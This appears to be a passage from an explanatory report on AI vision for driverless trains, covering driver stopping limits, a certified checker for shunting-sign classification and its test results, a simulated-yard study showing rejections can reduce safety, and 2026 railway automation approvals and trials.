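At 100 km/h, a train covers 60 metres in about two seconds, but a ten-car train needs about 500 metres to stop. Drivers therefore can't prevent many collisions even if they react immediately. In one analysis of accidents, drivers could have avoided about 28% of collisions in good visibility and 12% in all conditions.

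So a system could match a driver at night and still hit most of the obstacles in its path. The authority has to decide whether this is acceptable, because measurements can't settle it. There is a reasonable case for accepting it, since trains already run at night under these conditions. But replacing the driver might also remove other safeguards, such as noticing an unusual noise, so matching the driver's visual performance doesn't by itself show that the whole train is as safe.

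Transformation tests could make the comparison fairer by giving drivers and networks the same altered images. The low-contrast cube already resembles such a test, because the experimenters changed the object's colour and left the scene as it was. Its RGB colour was (157, 104, 48), compared with (241, 142, 42) for the bright cube. Researchers could also add fog, blur or darkness and compare how much each change lowers the detection rates of drivers and networks.

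### Checking signs against fixed rules

An independent checker accepts a network's answer only if the image also satisfies rules that engineers can inspect. Roßbach and Leuschel built such a checker for three German shunting signs in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023). All three signs show two half-discs and differ only in orientation. The sign means stop at 0° and allows the train to proceed at 45° and 90°.

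The network passes the image, the position of the sign and its label to the checker. The checker converts the sign to greyscale, finds the outlines of the shapes, and looks for two with similar areas and angles. It accepts the label only if their angle is within 18° of the expected value.

Rotating these signs preserves their labels only over a small range of angles. A stop sign tilted by 27° enters the range that the checker accepts for the 45° sign, so if the network also mistakes it for that sign, the checker will confirm the error. The tilt of about 9° estimated earlier for a train on a curve is below this limit, but a badly bent post could add enough tilt to reach it.

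Roßbach and Leuschel tested the checker with three sizes of the YOLOv8 detection network. They generated 28,283 images containing 43,638 signs.

| Network | Correct detections, without → with checker | False detections, without → with checker | Share of signs found, without → with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25,514 → 21,714 | 4,597 → 2 | 58% → 50% |
| Small | 26,790 → 22,831 | 3,545 → 3 | 61% → 52% |
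| Medium | 22,728 → 20,460 | 5,944 → 0 | 52% → 47% |

The checker removed nearly all the false detections, but it also rejected 10% to 15% of the correct ones. Each check took only about 0.7 milliseconds.

The test images were altered copies of a small number of sign photographs, changed in size, brightness, blur and noise and pasted onto pictures from train journeys. The different backgrounds help to find false detections, but the signs themselves vary little. If there were ten original photographs, for example, a perfect result would only show that the checker fails on less than about 26% of signs. The changes also included mirroring, which leaves the 0° and 90° signs unchanged but tilts the 45° sign in the wrong direction.

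A later study shows that rejecting a sign isn't always safe. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) connected the network and checker to a simulated train in a shunting yard. Some versions also used a map of signal positions and stopped the train if the network found no signal where the map showed one. The table gives the results of 500 runs for each version.

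| Version | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled (model units) |
|---|---|---|
| Network only | 100% | 6.4 |
| Network and checker | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Network and map | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Network, map and checker | 63.0% | 216.8 |
| Network and map, checker for proceed signals only | 80.4% | 247.0 |

The network alone was safe because it kept detecting stop signals that weren't there, so the train hardly moved. The checker eliminated these false detections but also rejected many real signals. Adding the checker to the map made the system less safe, since a train could pass a signal that changed to stop after the network correctly read it as "proceed". Checking only the proceed signals avoided most of this loss of safety, but it didn't improve on the map alone.

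These figures come from an imperfect network and a simplified yard, so they can't predict the risk on a real railway. But they show that engineers have to test the complete system, including what the train does after a rejection. Transformation tests can measure how often blur, darkness or noise makes the checker reject a real stop sign, and the simulation can then show whether those rejections lead to danger.

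In *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), the French company CLEARSY describes a similar design for track detection, which it developed for the International Union of Railways. A U-net proposes a clear track, and a separate controller checks its width and curvature and whether its rails are parallel. CLEARSY claims that safety then depends only on the controller, but gives no test results. The geometric rules could reject a badly shaped track, but they would also have to reject a well-shaped track that belongs to another train's route or has an obstacle on it.

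### Approvals and trials in 2026

No published 2026 approval seems to cover a neural network that replaces a driver's eyes on an open main line. The closest recent approval is for a different kind of automation. *Waldenburg Railway becomes first Swiss line to operate semi-automated GoA2 trains* (Higgins, 2026) reports that the Swiss transport authority approved automatic driving between Liestal and Waldenburg with a driver on board. The train receives its instructions by digital communication instead of reading trackside signals.

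In Germany, Siemens Mobility, Deutsche Bahn and their partners demonstrated a train that left its depot, detected obstacles and parked without a driver. The demonstration took place in early September on the site of a private railway, according to a sponsored article, *41,5 Millionen Euro für fahrerlose Züge*. A Romanian news report, *Trenul fără mecanic devine realitate! Test spectaculos în Germania*, says the results will be used first for standards and only later for approval.

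Sputnik's *Russia Puts Fully Self-Driving Train on Open City Rails* (2026) describes tests of a driverless Lastochka train in Moscow, with one remote operator watching up to four trains. An earlier version has carried passengers since August 2024, but with a driver on board. Sputnik is Russian state media, and its report gives no safety assessment or error rates.

Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, has started to set out what it expects from companies that use AI. In *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI in rail and road*, it promised a document on safety risks and regulatory expectations by the end of September 2026. In Germany, the next project, RemODtrAIn, will test obstacle detection in daily service on Berlin's S-Bahn. Tests and validation with vehicles are planned for 2028, according to Railway Technology's *Siemens Mobility consortium developing AI-based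 remote control trains*.
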